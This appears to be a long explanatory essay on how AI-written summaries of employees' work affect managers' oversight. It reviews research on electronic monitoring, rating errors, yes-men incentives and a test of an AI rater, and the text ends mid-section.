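# How AI summaries of employees affect managers' oversight, and what follows for overseeing AI agents

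## How managers judge work they do not see

In a performance appraisal, someone decides how well an employee has worked and whether to follow up with a rating, a bonus, a promotion, a warning or sometimes dismissal. That person is usually the employee's direct manager, who relies on what she saw, what she remembers and what other people have told her. In the last few years, companies have added summaries written by large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A manager can now ask a model to condense the documents about an employee's year into one page, and read that page instead of the documents.

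Economists who study delegation call the person who assigns work and must judge it the principal. They call the person who does the work the agent, but "agent" now also refers to AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so "employee" is the safer term. The work leaves a record of messages, code, calls and logs. Few principals read much of this record. They instead receive an account of it, and whoever or whatever produces the account is an intermediary, such as a colleague who writes peer feedback or a language model that writes a digest. An employee who describes his own work gives a self-report, and so does an AI agent that describes its work to whoever assigned the task.

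### How little a manager can watch

*Span of Control*, Harter's analysis for the polling firm Gallup, reports that US managers had an average of 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier. A minority of very large teams raises the average. The median is still five or six, and about two-thirds of managers have fewer than ten direct reports. 97% of managers also have work of their own, which takes a median of 40% of their time.

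A manager with twelve people, a 160-hour month and the median load of her own work has 96 hours for managing, or eight hours per person. That time also has to cover planning, hiring and meetings. If she spent all of it watching people work, she would see 5% of each employee's month, or 10% if she managed six people. Benjamin Levick, who leads AI and operations at the corporate card company Ramp, gave a lower figure in a Bloomberg report that Carrier Management reprinted. He imagined a manager who has a few hours for a review, reads "the 2% of things they could get through" and writes the review from that. His figure was an illustration, but it is the right order of magnitude.

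Managers judge work they do not see partly from what others tell them. *A preliminary investigation of the sources of information used by raters* (Raymark and colleagues, 1999) reports a survey of 135 raters in six organisations about where they got their information for appraisals. The raters used several sources, including second-hand information, and they sought information as well as receiving it. How many sources a rater used varied with job level and number of subordinates. The survey is old and relies on raters' descriptions of their own habits, so it cannot establish how much weight second-hand information carries relative to direct observation. It is evidence against treating managers as passive readers, though. A manager who used to ask around about an employee might also check the information behind an AI summary.

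How much managers depend on accounts of the work also varies by job. A shop supervisor who stocks shelves beside her staff sees much of their work, while a manager whose team writes software from five cities sees mostly text.

### One employee, four kinds of output

Suppose a manager at a software company receives a monthly digest with one page on each of twelve employees. A language model writes it from support tickets, chat messages, call transcripts and peer comments. One of them, a support engineer, spent most of March on a single recurring fault at a large customer. He found the cause, and the customer stayed. An AI system could give his manager any of four things about that month.

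| Form | What the manager receives |
|---|---|
| Raw data | His 31 tickets, with times, messages and the customers' replies |
| Score | 2.6 out of 5 |
| Recommendation | "Start a coaching plan" |
| Written summary | "Closed 31 tickets against a team average of 58. Replied slowly on two urgent cases. Colleagues find him helpful." |

When the manager gets raw data, she knows she still has to interpret it. A score is clearly a judgment, and a low one gives her a reason to ask what went into it. She has to accept or refuse a recommendation, so she can hardly miss that there is a decision to make. The summary states no judgment and recommends nothing. Each of its three sentences may be true, and she would probably read them as information. Yet someone or something has already chosen to put the ticket count first, to use the word "slowly", and to leave out the customer's fault. Those choices have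 most of the effect of a low rating, but she can't accept or reject them because she never sees them as choices.

Dellarocas (2026) argues in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews* that AI drafting pushes reviews towards one confident tone, so that thin and solid evidence sound alike and "poor information" becomes "harder to detect". A hesitant, badly written note from a colleague at least lets the reader see that the writer was unsure.

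Human intermediaries also select and reword information, and a department head who briefs a director leaves out far more than any digest does. The case against AI summaries therefore has to depend on what the manager can do about the selection, not just on the fact that it happens.

### Formal and effective oversight

Oversight is formal when the overseer has the right and the duty to review and decide, and effective when she can detect that an account is wrong and change the outcome. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions for effectiveness. The overseer needs causal power, which she lacks if the stop button is broken or everyone ignores her objections by default. She needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and to know which action would reduce it. She also needs self-control,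 the ability to choose a course and carry it through, and fatigue or a very dull task can take it away. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes as the motivation to do the job properly.

Sterz and colleagues had in mind people who supervise AI systems, and they took the purpose of supervision to be reducing risk. A manager supervises people, but once she relies on AI summaries of their work, she also supervises the tool, even if her job description doesn't mention it. Their standard is reasonable for her too, since they ask only for enough knowledge to fulfil the role's purpose.

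The support engineer's manager meets three of the four conditions. She can rewrite any sentence of his review and change his rating, she is rested, and she wants to be fair. She does not meet the fourth, because she does not know about the customer's fault. Her oversight of his appraisal is therefore formal but not effective, and an auditor who checked her permissions and signature would not see the problem.

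A person can review decisions and still make no difference to them, as a Dutch case from outside ordinary line management shows. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers who had challenged Uber's use of algorithms to manage, fine and dismiss them. Uber argued that humans had reviewed the decisions. According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023), the court found that these reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act".

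### What companies use now

Corporate rules tend to let managers use AI to help write reviews but not to make the judgments in them. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan and Others Let AI Into Performance Reviews, Cautiously* (November 2025) reports that JPMorgan Chase lets managers draft reviews with help from an internal chatbot. According to the fuller text in Carrier Management, managers may not use AI to assign performance scores or to make pay or promotion decisions, and the bank warns them that the technology does not replace human judgment. Finextra, drawing on the *Financial Times*, adds that staff generate the text from their own prompts and are responsible for what they submit.

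Drawing the line there makes sense as long as the manager makes the judgment and the chatbot only words it. It protects less when the tool also collects the evidence, as Citi's Performance Assist does. Citi's head of total rewards told HR Dive that the tool, launched in October 2025, gathers information on an employee from the bank's systems and writes the first draft of the manager's evaluation. Managers remain "fully responsible" for the final version. Employees can opt out, and fewer than 1% have. Citi takes this as a sign that they are comfortable with the tool, but it could also mean that few people want their manager to see them refuse. Since June 2025, employees with access to Citi's AI tools have also been able to use them to draft their self-evaluations, so a manager may be working from AI-written drafts of both evaluations.

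At the consulting firm Accenture, an account of an employee's work can pass through several steps before it reaches senior leaders. SHRM, the association of human resources professionals, reported in March 2024 that Accenture would soon introduce an AI performance summary combining feedback, recognition and results against objectives. The summary was intended for calibration, the meetings in which leaders compare ratings across teams. *Accenture's top HR chief says the company's AI tool has helped employees* (Morse, 2025) describes how the feedback is written. After a project, an employee rates a colleague as "great work", "neutral" or "needs improvement". The AI drafts a comment from the answers, and the employee edits and sends it. The comments accumulate in an "anytime performance summary", and Angela Beatty, the head of human resources, brings such summaries to talent discussions with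 the chief executive.

Beatty credits the tool with improving feedback as well as increasing it. Employees used it more than three million times in about nine months, and the amount of feedback rose by 89%. These are the company's own figures, and they measure volume, not whether the comments fit the work. A colleague who clicks "great work" and sends the draft unchanged gives very little information, but by the time the comment reaches the chief executive, it may read like a considered opinion.

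Rippling, a payroll software company, went further on 25 September 2024 by launching Talent Signal, a product that rates employees (Bloomberg Law, *Rippling Introduces AI-Based Tool to Evaluate Worker Performance*, 2024). According to Rippling's *Meet Talent Signal*, the system processes a new hire's first 90 days of work, using source code for engineers and emails and chats for support staff, with sales calls to follow. It then labels the hire "high potential", "typical" or "pay attention", and the manager can respond with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For hires labelled "high potential" or "pay attention", it also writes a detailed report with links to examples in the source systems. Those links are the most useful feature for oversight, because a manager who doubts the report can go straight to the work it cites. However, they lead only to examples the system picked, and Rippling describes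 no such report for hires labelled "typical", whom the system may have misjudged.

It is uncertain how many managers use tools like these, and companies with products to sell paid for many of the surveys. The latest and largest was commissioned by monday.com, which makes work-management software. In April 2026, Nielsen surveyed 1,701 directors and senior managers in seven countries, all at organisations with at least 500 people. Business Quarter's *AI reshapes management workloads and employee assessments* (2026) reports that 39% of them used AI to draft individual performance reviews (45% in the United Kingdom). Headway, another company, surveyed 1,000 managers and found that 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review, according to TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*. The article compares this with 41% in a similar survey a year earlier,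 which appears to be a ZeroBounce survey of 1,000 US professionals that TechRadar had also covered.

The two surveys had different sponsors and asked different people different questions, so the fall from 41% to 33% is not evidence of a trend. A bigger weakness is that none of the figures distinguishes managers who have a chatbot polish their own notes from managers who receive an AI-written account of work they have not looked at. Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025) found it similarly unclear whether companies are buying help with writing or handing over part of the judgment.

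The work itself is also becoming harder to judge, because AI now drafts much of it. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) reports that 63% of the 200 Singapore respondents to the monday.com survey found it harder than before to gauge an employee's original contribution. A manager who distrusts the AI summary and opens the files may find polished documents and still not know how much of the thinking was the employee's.

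### The argument in five premises

For the manager of twelve, the worry comes to this:

1. Managers judge mostly from accounts of work, and seldom from watching it.
2. An AI summary changes which facts reach the manager and how those facts sound.
3. Managers seldom test the summary against the record.
4. Rewards follow the summary, and employees adapt to it.
5. So the manager keeps the right to decide, while the intermediary settles much of the outcome.

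The fifth claim is the conclusion and depends on the other four. The first is the least controversial and has little to do with AI, since it would have been true in any large firm a century ago.

The second change could be for better or worse, depending on how well managers judge work without AI summaries, and their record is poor. A summary from a model that processes the whole month might include the support engineer's work on the fault, which a manager who reads 2% of the record would probably miss. Levick's defence of these tools rests on that possibility, and the defence is strong.

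The conclusion depends most on the third premise. If the manager opened the tickets whenever something in the digest looked odd, she would catch some of its errors, and the conclusion would be weaker. She would still miss the errors that look normal, because a digest that describes a struggling employee as solid gives her no reason to open the tickets.

The first half of the fourth premise is close to how companies already work. Lauren Hicks, a lawyer who represents employers, told Bloomberg Government that decisions about pay, promotions and layoffs all draw on the evaluation, so if the input was flawed, every later decision "inherits that bias." The harm from the second half would build more slowly. Once the support engineer realizes that the digest includes ticket counts but not difficult faults, he has a reason to close easy tickets in April and leave the next difficult fault to somebody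 else. If he does, the digest will match the record, so checking one against the other won't reveal the problem.

"Much of the outcome" in the fifth premise is a matter of degree, which an experiment could in principle measure. Two groups of managers would rate the same employees, with access to the same records but different summaries. Similar ratings would mean that the managers are still deciding, and larger differences would mean that the summaries determine more of the outcome.

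## What electronic monitoring does to performance, stress and trust

One reply to the first premise is that managers no longer need to rely on accounts, because software can monitor the work for them. Electronic performance monitoring means using technology to observe, record and analyse how employees work. Call centres used it decades ago, and researchers have studied it since the 1980s. Economic theory predicts that monitoring will improve performance. Employees know more about their own effort than their managers do, and monitoring narrows that gap, which helps managers reward good work and correct bad work. If performance doesn't improve, either managers are learning little from the data or something else is cancelling the benefit.

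### What the systems record

*Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (Kalischko and Riedl, 2021) distinguishes monitoring of private matters, work behaviour and performance. In a call centre, these could mean counting an employee's visits to the bathroom, recording his conversations with colleagues, and logging the number and length of his calls. Newer tools also let employers take screenshots, log keystrokes, track location and issue badges with microphones. Employers can collect such data on an organisation, a department, a team or one person, and employees have less privacy as the group gets smaller.

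Electronic monitoring captures only the evidence that work leaves in a computer system. It would have logged the support engineer's 31 tickets, his reply times and his hours online, but not that the fault was unusually hard or that the customer was thinking of leaving, unless somebody had written that down. Simple, repetitive tasks are the easiest to monitor, so there is the most research on jobs where a count comes close to measuring the work itself, and the least on jobs like his, where the manager needs the most help.

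### Two large meta-analyses

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies on a common scale, in this case the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 between monitoring and stress would mean that knowing whether an employer monitors someone doesn't help predict how stressed that person is.

Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and they found that it raises stress. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, pooled 233 results from 70 samples. Some of their studies were experiments that switched monitoring on for only some people. Others compared monitored with unmonitored groups, or asked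 employees how much their employer monitored them. The averages were small:

| Outcome | Samples | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −.10 | −.16 to −.04 |
| Stress | 34 | .11 | .05 to .17 |
| Performance | 32 | −.01 | −.06 to .03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | .09 | .02 to .16 |

With a correlation of .11, a randomly chosen monitored employee would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. This assumes groups of equal size and bell-shaped distributions. Siegel and colleagues argue that even small effects of monitoring matter, because many people work under it for hours a day over many years.

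The average correlation between monitoring and performance is near zero and its confidence interval is narrow, so a large average benefit is very unlikely. Siegel and colleagues estimate, however, that the true correlation varies between studies with a standard deviation of .10, which would put about two-thirds of settings between −.11 and .09. Monitoring probably improves performance slightly at some employers and reduces it slightly at others.

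Counterproductive behaviour includes loafing online, wasting the employer's resources and humiliating colleagues. Monitoring is supposed to deter this behaviour, so a positive correlation between the two is a problem for the case for monitoring. Employees may see monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate. But employers who already have problems with misconduct may also monitor more, and we can't tell from the correlation which explanation is right.

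An earlier version of the other analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), breaks down results by outcome for 73 samples and 17,512 people. Monitoring's correlation with overall performance was .05, with an interval from −.01 to .12. The correlation was .11 for task performance, or how well people did their core job, and the interval excluded zero. For contextual performance, such as helping colleagues, it was −.01. The result for core tasks gives some support for monitoring, but it is small, and the larger 2023 analysis found no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

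The two teams agree that monitoring is associated with more stress, but disagree about how consistent the association is. In the 2020 version by Ravid and colleagues, the correlation was .19 and hardly changed with the type of monitoring. Siegel and colleagues found .16 in real workplaces and .00 in laboratories. They think laboratory studies underestimate the harm, which is plausible for tasks such as putting wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. But nearly all the workplace studies lacked random assignment, so the workplace correlation may instead arise because employers monitor already stressful jobs most closely. The two analyses also drew on much the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

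### Purpose, openness and intrusion

Average effects could hide large differences between a safety camera and a keystroke counter. Ravid and colleagues therefore classify monitoring by its stated purpose, how far it intrudes on privacy and autonomy, how continuous it is, and how much employees know about it. Their 2020 version gives these correlations by purpose, with an asterisk where the confidence interval excludes zero:

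| Stated purpose | Attitudes to work | Performance | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal, loss prevention or profit | −.20* | .05 | .15* |
| Development and training | .20 | too few studies | no studies |
| Administration and safety | .05* | .16* | .16 |
| None given | −.27 | −.07 | .19* |

The evidence that employers should monitor to develop people, and not to punish them, is weaker than the table suggests. The .20 for development comes from only three samples, and the interval runs from −.26 to .61, which is compatible with better attitudes, worse ones or no change. Siegel and colleagues also looked at purpose and found no strong support for treating the categories differently. They had only two performance samples with a developmental purpose, and the correlation was .00.

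The evidence for openness and restraint is somewhat better. Ravid and colleagues compared kinds of monitoring directly in 2020 and found better attitudes where systems were more transparent and less invasive. *Monitoring what and how*, a survey of 190 student workers, found worse attitudes where monitoring was close, unpredictable or aimed at individuals. Workers also volunteered less help where monitoring was unpredictable or aimed at individuals. Kalischko and Riedl list five studies in which fully announcing the monitoring reduced its effect on stress. An employer can probably make monitoring less unpleasant by explaining it, though Ravid and colleagues found higher stress regardless of the kind of monitoring.

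The research on trust is thin. Of nine studies that Kalischko and Riedl reviewed, five reported that monitoring lowered employees' trust, three that it raised trust, and one that it made no difference. This count ignores each study's size and quality, but it gives some reason to doubt that monitoring always lowers trust. In one of the three studies that found an increase, trust rose more when the employer announced the monitoring fully and supervisors were supportive.

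Performance targets and feedback appear to make the effects of monitoring worse. In the data from Siegel and colleagues, monitoring with targets correlated at −.25 with job satisfaction, compared with −.08 without targets, but only two samples (120 people) had targets. Monitoring with feedback correlated at .27 with stress, compared with −.02 without feedback. But every sample without feedback came from a laboratory, and three of the four with feedback came from real workplaces, so the feedback comparison may just reflect the difference between laboratory and workplace again.

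The difficulty of the work could matter more for someone like the support engineer. Kalischko and Riedl list seven studies in which monitoring had a less favourable effect on performance when tasks were hard. If that holds for office work, monitoring will affect his work on the fault that took him most of March less favourably than his work on routine tickets, which he could close without it.

### What workers hid on an open factory floor

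*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) studied a mobile phone factory in southern China, then the second largest in the world. Managers could see across floors the length of football fields. Hat colours marked each person's role, and computers tracked output in real time. Three Chinese-born students took jobs on the assembly lines, and their co-workers did not know they were researchers.

The co-workers soon taught the students two ways of doing the job: one that followed the posted rules, for when a manager came into view, and another that was usually quicker. On one task, the rules required workers to fit each bar-coded cover before scanning it. Workers instead scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll, and one student judged that this let them apply the codes at least four times as fast. Workers also used the coloured hats, which were meant to help them find people with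 expertise, to spot managers coming.

Workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they had no financial reason to invent faster methods or to hide them. They told the students that explaining an improvement took more effort than concealing it, and that they lacked the kind of data managers would accept as proof. The whiteboard at the end of the line showed output exactly on target every hour, but one student noticed that the person who filled it in wrote 240 without looking at the computer's count. Managers who relied on this self-report would have learned that the line met its targets, but not how it did so or which hours had gone badly.

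Bernstein then ran an experiment based on a worker's idea. The factory hung curtains around two randomly chosen lines. Each line had a day and a night shift, so four of 32 line-shifts worked behind curtains for five months. Their output rose from 216 defect-free USB data cards an hour to 240, while output on the other 28 went from 219 to 218. The gain relative to those 28 was about 11.5%, or nearer 7% in models that allow for differences between individual lines. The night shift also improved, even though it thought the curtains were there for the day shift, which makes it unlikely that workers were just responding to special attention.

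Workers attributed the gain about equally to three changes: they could fix small problems on the spot, try out ideas before having to defend them, and work without interruptions or the need to perform for visitors. So part of the gain came from fewer distractions and had little to do with what managers knew.

With the curtains up, managers could no longer see how people worked, but they still had the electronic count of what the line produced. After about a month, analysts noticed the higher output, and people went behind the curtain to find out what had changed. Managers learned more from an accurate count and a visit with a purpose than they had from a clear view of the whole floor.

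The study covered one factory, with curtains around only two physical lines, and its workers wanted to do well. Workers who wanted to do less could also do so behind a curtain. Bernstein shows that closer observation can reduce what managers learn, but not how often this happens. An office employee who knows that software processes his messages has a similar reason to keep untidy experiments out of them, or to write with the software in mind.

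### Better feedback and the cost of saying that AI wrote it

Results for monitoring tend to be more favourable where someone uses the recordings to tell employees what to change. In an earlier meta-analysis, Carroll (2006) found a positive correlation between monitoring as a source of feedback and performance. In *The Invisible Eye?*, Bhave (2014) found that employees who were assessed more often had better call quality.

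Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, put this to an experimental test at a large financial services company in Asia. For a month, 265 recent hires each made 100 calls a day to people who had fallen behind on loans. Each hire received a daily email about mistakes in five of the previous day's calls, with better wording to use next time. For about half of them, an AI system produced the feedback, and for the rest a quality-control manager did. Separately, and also at random, the company told about half of the hires that the feedback came from AI and the others that it came from a manager. Some of them were therefore misinformed, which let the researchers separate the quality of the feedback from people's reactions to its source. The table gives the average amount each employee collected per day, in local currency:

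| Actual source of the feedback | Employee believed it was AI | Employee believed it was a manager |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Manager | 9,994 | 10,489 |

AI feedback raised collections by 12.9%, and telling employees that AI had produced the feedback lowered them by 5.4%. An honest employer can only choose between human feedback identified as human and AI feedback identified as AI, and collections were still about 7% higher with AI. Hiding the source would have earned the company more, but it would have meant deceiving staff and, in some places, possibly breaking the law.

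The AI feedback seems to have been more thorough. The AI emails listed about 24 mistakes, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and offered more suggestions for each. Longer feedback isn't necessarily better, but the employees who received the AI feedback also brought in more money. Those who believed that AI had assessed them trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. Tong and colleagues found that the loss from disclosure was smaller for employees who had been at the company longer, and they suggest giving AI feedback to veterans and human feedback to novices. Nobody in the experiment had been there longer than seven months, so that advice goes well beyond the evidence.

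These results are from 2021 and concern an older kind of system, which transcribed speech and compared it with a bank of good practice, on a task where a company can write down what a good call sounds like. Current language models can handle work that is much less structured, and employees are more used to AI, so neither percentage is a safe guide to the effect of an AI summary today. The managers in the experiment only trained people, while the human resources department decided on promotions and dismissals. The experiment shows that a machine can extract more useful coaching than a busy manager from the same five calls, but it did not test whether the machine's help would improve a manager's judgement of an employee.

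### What more data gives the manager

Researchers have rarely studied how monitoring affects the person who receives the data. Siegel and colleagues call its effect on supervisors "largely unknown", and the few studies they cite suggest that supervisors lose some freedom because they have to manage towards the indicators. The lack of an average gain in performance is only indirect evidence about managers' knowledge, since the benefit of better-informed managers could be offset by the harm of more stressed employees.

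Still, the factory and the call centre suggest that data become knowledge when they measure something close to what the manager wants to know. A count of defect-free units is very close to that, so a factory manager can act on a change in it. A count of closed tickets is much further from what a support engineer's manager wants to know, and counting more often or more precisely would not bring it closer.

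A manager with a complete recording of employees' work still doesn't have time to review it all. In the experiment by Tong and colleagues, each manager reviewed about 110 calls a day from 22 employees. This was a normal workload for people whose job was to review calls, but it covered only 5% of the calls those employees made. The AI system could have processed far more, but the company limited it to the same five calls per employee to keep the comparison fair. If it had processed all 100 of each employee's calls, a manager who wanted to know about the other 95 would have had to read what the system wrote about them. The first premise therefore holds even if software does the monitoring, because the more monitoring adds to the record, the more the manager depends on someone or something to condense it.

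## How human appraisals go wrong, and whether AI raters do better

Whether a person or an AI summarizes the record, the manager still has to judge the employee, often with a number from 1 to 5. Psychologists have studied such ratings since at least 1920. They have found that a rating often depends more on the rater than on the employee, so AI has a low standard to beat.

### What goes into a rating

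Researchers treat a rating as a sum:

rating = true performance + rater effect + noise

The rater effect is whatever the rater brings to the score, such as a habit of marking generously or a dislike of the employee. Noise is the part that would change if the same rater filled in the form on another day. Variance measures how widely numbers spread. If the three parts are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings, so each part accounts for a share of the differences between scores. To estimate the shares, researchers need several people to rate each employee. The idiosyncratic rater effect is what one rater's scores have in common with each other but not with anyone else's.

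Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, estimated these shares for two groups of managers (2,350 and 2,142 people). Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves.

| Source of differences between ratings | 2,350 managers | 2,142 managers |
|---|---|---|
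| Idiosyncratic rater effect | 62% | 53% |
| Performance of the person rated | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

The remaining few percent reflect the rater's position, such as boss or subordinate. If performance accounts for 21% of the variance, one person's rating correlates with true performance at about .46 (the square root of .21).

Some of the rater effect reflects real differences in what raters know. A colleague who heard the support engineer calm an angry customer knows something his manager doesn't, but this method would attribute her higher score to her habits as a rater. The performance share has the opposite problem, because it includes any mistake that all the raters make. If they all overrate confident speakers, the inflated part of those scores is counted as performance.

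Hoffman, Lance and colleagues argue in *Rater source effects are alive and well after all* (2010) that earlier research used misspecified models, which hid real differences between the views of bosses, peers and subordinates. Some differences that look like raters' personal habits may therefore come from their positions. However, a newer paper, *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, still attributes much of the variance to raters. It reanalyses supervisors' ratings of 392 employees in one sample and 342 in another, and attributes more than 49% of the variance to raters and more than 27% to general performance.

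Researchers can also compare ratings with measured results. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991) describes a meta-analysis by Heneman, who searched more than 50 years of research and found only 23 such studies, covering 3,178 workers. Supervisors' ratings correlated with results at .27 on average. The ratings and the results may have measured different parts of the job, so the supervisors were not necessarily wrong.

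Hunter's analysis of 14 studies, which the council also describes, found that employees' knowledge of the job affected supervisors' ratings twice as much as their performance on a sample of the work did. This may be because supervisors mostly meet employees in discussions, where knowledge is easier to judge than performance. This explanation fits the first premise, since a discussion of work is another account of it.

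*What Do Performance Appraisals Do?* (Cappelli and Conyon, 2016) examined appraisals at one US firm from 2001 to 2007 and found them informative. Individuals' scores varied considerably from year to year, so managers there were not just repeating a fixed opinion of each person. The appraisals also drove important parts of the employment contract, so errors in them matter.

### Errors that nobody intends

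*Performance Appraisal Systems*, an OpenStax textbook chapter, lists the common errors. One is leniency, where a rater scores nearly everyone high. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026), which collects figures from published studies, reports that 82% of ratings were a 4 or a 5 in one firm that Baker, Gibbs and Holmström studied. Another error is central tendency, where a rater puts nearly everyone in the middle. Among managers in the German part of a multinational company, 74% of ratings were a 3. Either error can give the support engineer the same number as a colleague who did much less.

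A company that hires well may have few poor performers, so high scores don't prove leniency. Leniency is clear only when the scale sets the share of employees who belong at each level, as when one level is the bottom fifth and the rater puts almost nobody in it.

The halo effect is a failure to separate the different aspects of someone's work. A manager who admires an employee's technical skill may also give him high marks for punctuality, which she has never checked. The National Research Council suggests this could happen because supervisors turn what they see into general judgments such as "competent" or "mature", and remember the judgments. When they later have to rate specific behaviour, they may reconstruct it from the judgment. Some people are good at every aspect of their work, though, so similar scores across a form can be accurate.

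Recency error means giving too much weight to the last weeks before a review. If the engineer solved his customer's problem in March and the review is in December, the nine months of routine tickets since then may outweigh it in the manager's rating. Employees who know about this error can coast early in the year and work hard just before the review.

Training managers can reduce some of these errors. In a study by Fay and Latham that the council describes, untrained raters made between one and a half and three times as many errors as raters who had attended a four-hour workshop, where they practised on videotaped behaviour and discussed their mistakes. Other reviews found smaller effects, and it is unclear how long the benefits last. Still, a fair trial of AI would compare it with both trained and untrained managers.

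### Managers who bend ratings on purpose

Training and better information help managers who want to rate accurately, but many managers have other aims. In 1987, Longenecker, Sims and Gioia interviewed executives at large organisations about how they appraised their subordinates. The executives averaged more than 20 years of work experience, 13 of them in management. Jantz (2003), in *An Analysis of the Political Considerations That Influence the Performance Appraisal Process*, reports that the researchers counted something as a finding only if at least 72% of the executives had raised it. By that standard, the executives cared more about using appraisals to reward and motivate people than about accuracy, and they thought they had the discretion to raise or lower scores for that purpose.

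The National Research Council describes similar findings from interviews in the US Navy. Before filling in the form, most raters considered what a high or low rating would lead to, then chose the scores most likely to produce the outcome they wanted, such as a promotion for someone they thought deserved it. According to HKUST's (2010) summary of research by Wang, Wong and Kwong, a rater's goals also affect the ratings of strong and weak performers differently. The same rater may inflate one person's score and deflate another's, so a company can't correct the distortion by subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's score.

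These executives may have had good reasons. A low rating may reduce someone's pay, and the manager then has to work with that person the next day. Some researchers think that brutally frank ratings would often do more harm than good. Executives are less relaxed about politics when others rate them. In *Delving into the Dark Side*, Gioia and Longenecker (1994) found that executives strongly believed the evaluations they received were open to political influence, including a superior's personal agenda.

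An AI summary can help only a manager who lacks information, such as one who doesn't know about the engineer's fault. Another manager may know about it but give him a 3 because she has promised the only 5 to somebody else. She could even use a lukewarm summary as cover for a score she had already chosen.

Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, argue that firms protect themselves from favouritism by making pay depend less on ratings, by tying wages to jobs and by following bureaucratic rules. Such rules waste some information about who performs well, but they limit the damage one unfair manager can do. A company that trusted AI ratings enough to drop the rules would lose that protection.

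### Why employees repeat what the boss believes

Senior managers could try to stop favouritism by checking supervisors' decisions, but Prendergast and Topel warn that this creates "yes men", people who report whatever the boss already thinks. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that the way a firm pays people can cause this conformity, even if nobody is timid or vain.

Suppose the manager asks the support engineer how many days a permanent repair will take. She privately guesses 10. He investigates, and his evidence points to 20. Nobody will ever learn the correct number, so she can judge his answer only against her guess, and she rewards him for being close to it.

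As long as the subordinate doesn't know his manager's guess, his own investigation is his best clue to what she thinks, because both of them are estimating the same thing. He therefore does best to investigate carefully and report what he finds. Once he learns that she thinks 10, he does better by answering 12 than by reporting his own finding. She then takes his answer as confirmation of her guess, although much of it is based on her own opinion.

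The firm would like to reward effort, but the reward also makes employees conform. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep employees honest. Conformity is also likely to make decision-making more centralised.

In Prendergast's model, a sensible boss hides her opinion until the employee has reported. *Why Yes Men*, a blog post about the model, makes the good objection that real bosses with yes men usually make their opinions plain. It suggests that these bosses have their own bosses, who also judge them by whether their staff agree with them. The model shows that employees have an incentive to agree with the boss, but not how many give in to it. One reader of the post replied that where he had worked, disagreeing with management was more fashionable.

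Under this model, AI may have an advantage because software that processes tickets has no bonus at stake and no access to the manager's opinion unless she supplies it. But she may supply it without thinking. If she begins her prompt with "he has been slow this year" and asks for a draft review, the draft may repeat her view in better prose, and she may treat it as a second opinion.

### Rilke and Sliwka's test of an AI rater

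The best argument for an AI rater is that it can consider the whole year's record, giving early months as much weight as recent ones, and apply the same standard to all employees, even those with different managers. It also doesn't have to work alongside the people it rates poorly, which can make human managers lenient.

Rilke and Sliwka tested part of this argument by having GPT-5-mini rate people in three settings, each with a clearer standard of performance than the one before. GPT-5-mini is a small OpenAI model that newer systems have since outperformed.

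They began with the chief executives of the S&P 500, a list of large US companies. The model received each executive's name and company and had to rate his or her performance in 2024 from 1 to 5. In one version, the scale had ordinary labels, from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". In another, each number stood for a fifth of the executives, so a correct set of answers would put about 20% in every row of this table:

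| Rating | Human ratings in the German part of the multinational | GPT-5-mini, ordinary labels | GPT-5-mini, scale in fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% | 33.6% |
| 3 | 74.1% | 60.6% | 49.3% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The model's ratings also showed leniency and central tendency. Even with the scale defined in fifths, the model put only one executive in 500 (0.2%) in the bottom fifth. Rating five executives in one prompt spread the scores out more, but the share in the bottom fifth rose only to 0.8%, and the average score went up. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model's leniency and central tendency came from its training text, because people who write about leaders tend to be positive and avoid harsh judgments. However, the model had no documents about the executives' work that year, so the test was closer to rating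 reputations than to appraising performance from a record.

In the next test, GPT-5-mini wrote short applications for three entry-level jobs, each aimed at one of five quality levels. A separate instance of the model then rated them without knowing the intended level. With ordinary labels, it gave most of the worst applications a 2 or a 3. Rating five applications at a time helped more than comparison had with the executives, reducing the model's average distance from the intended level from about 0.75 points to 0.51. When the scale was also defined in fifths, the model put roughly 20% of the applications in each category. But the same model wrote and judged the applications, and AI evaluators can favor AI-written text, so applications written by humans might be harder for it to rate.

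The last test had a right answer. In an earlier experiment by Kusterer and Sliwka, online workers typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, ten to a page. Each human rater saw a worker's result on one random page and had to estimate the percentage the worker got right across all ten pages. The raters knew that the average worker got 42.5% right. One page is a small sample, so a rater should adjust the result on that page towards the average. For example, if a worker got 80% of one page right, the best estimate for all ten pages is lower than 80%.

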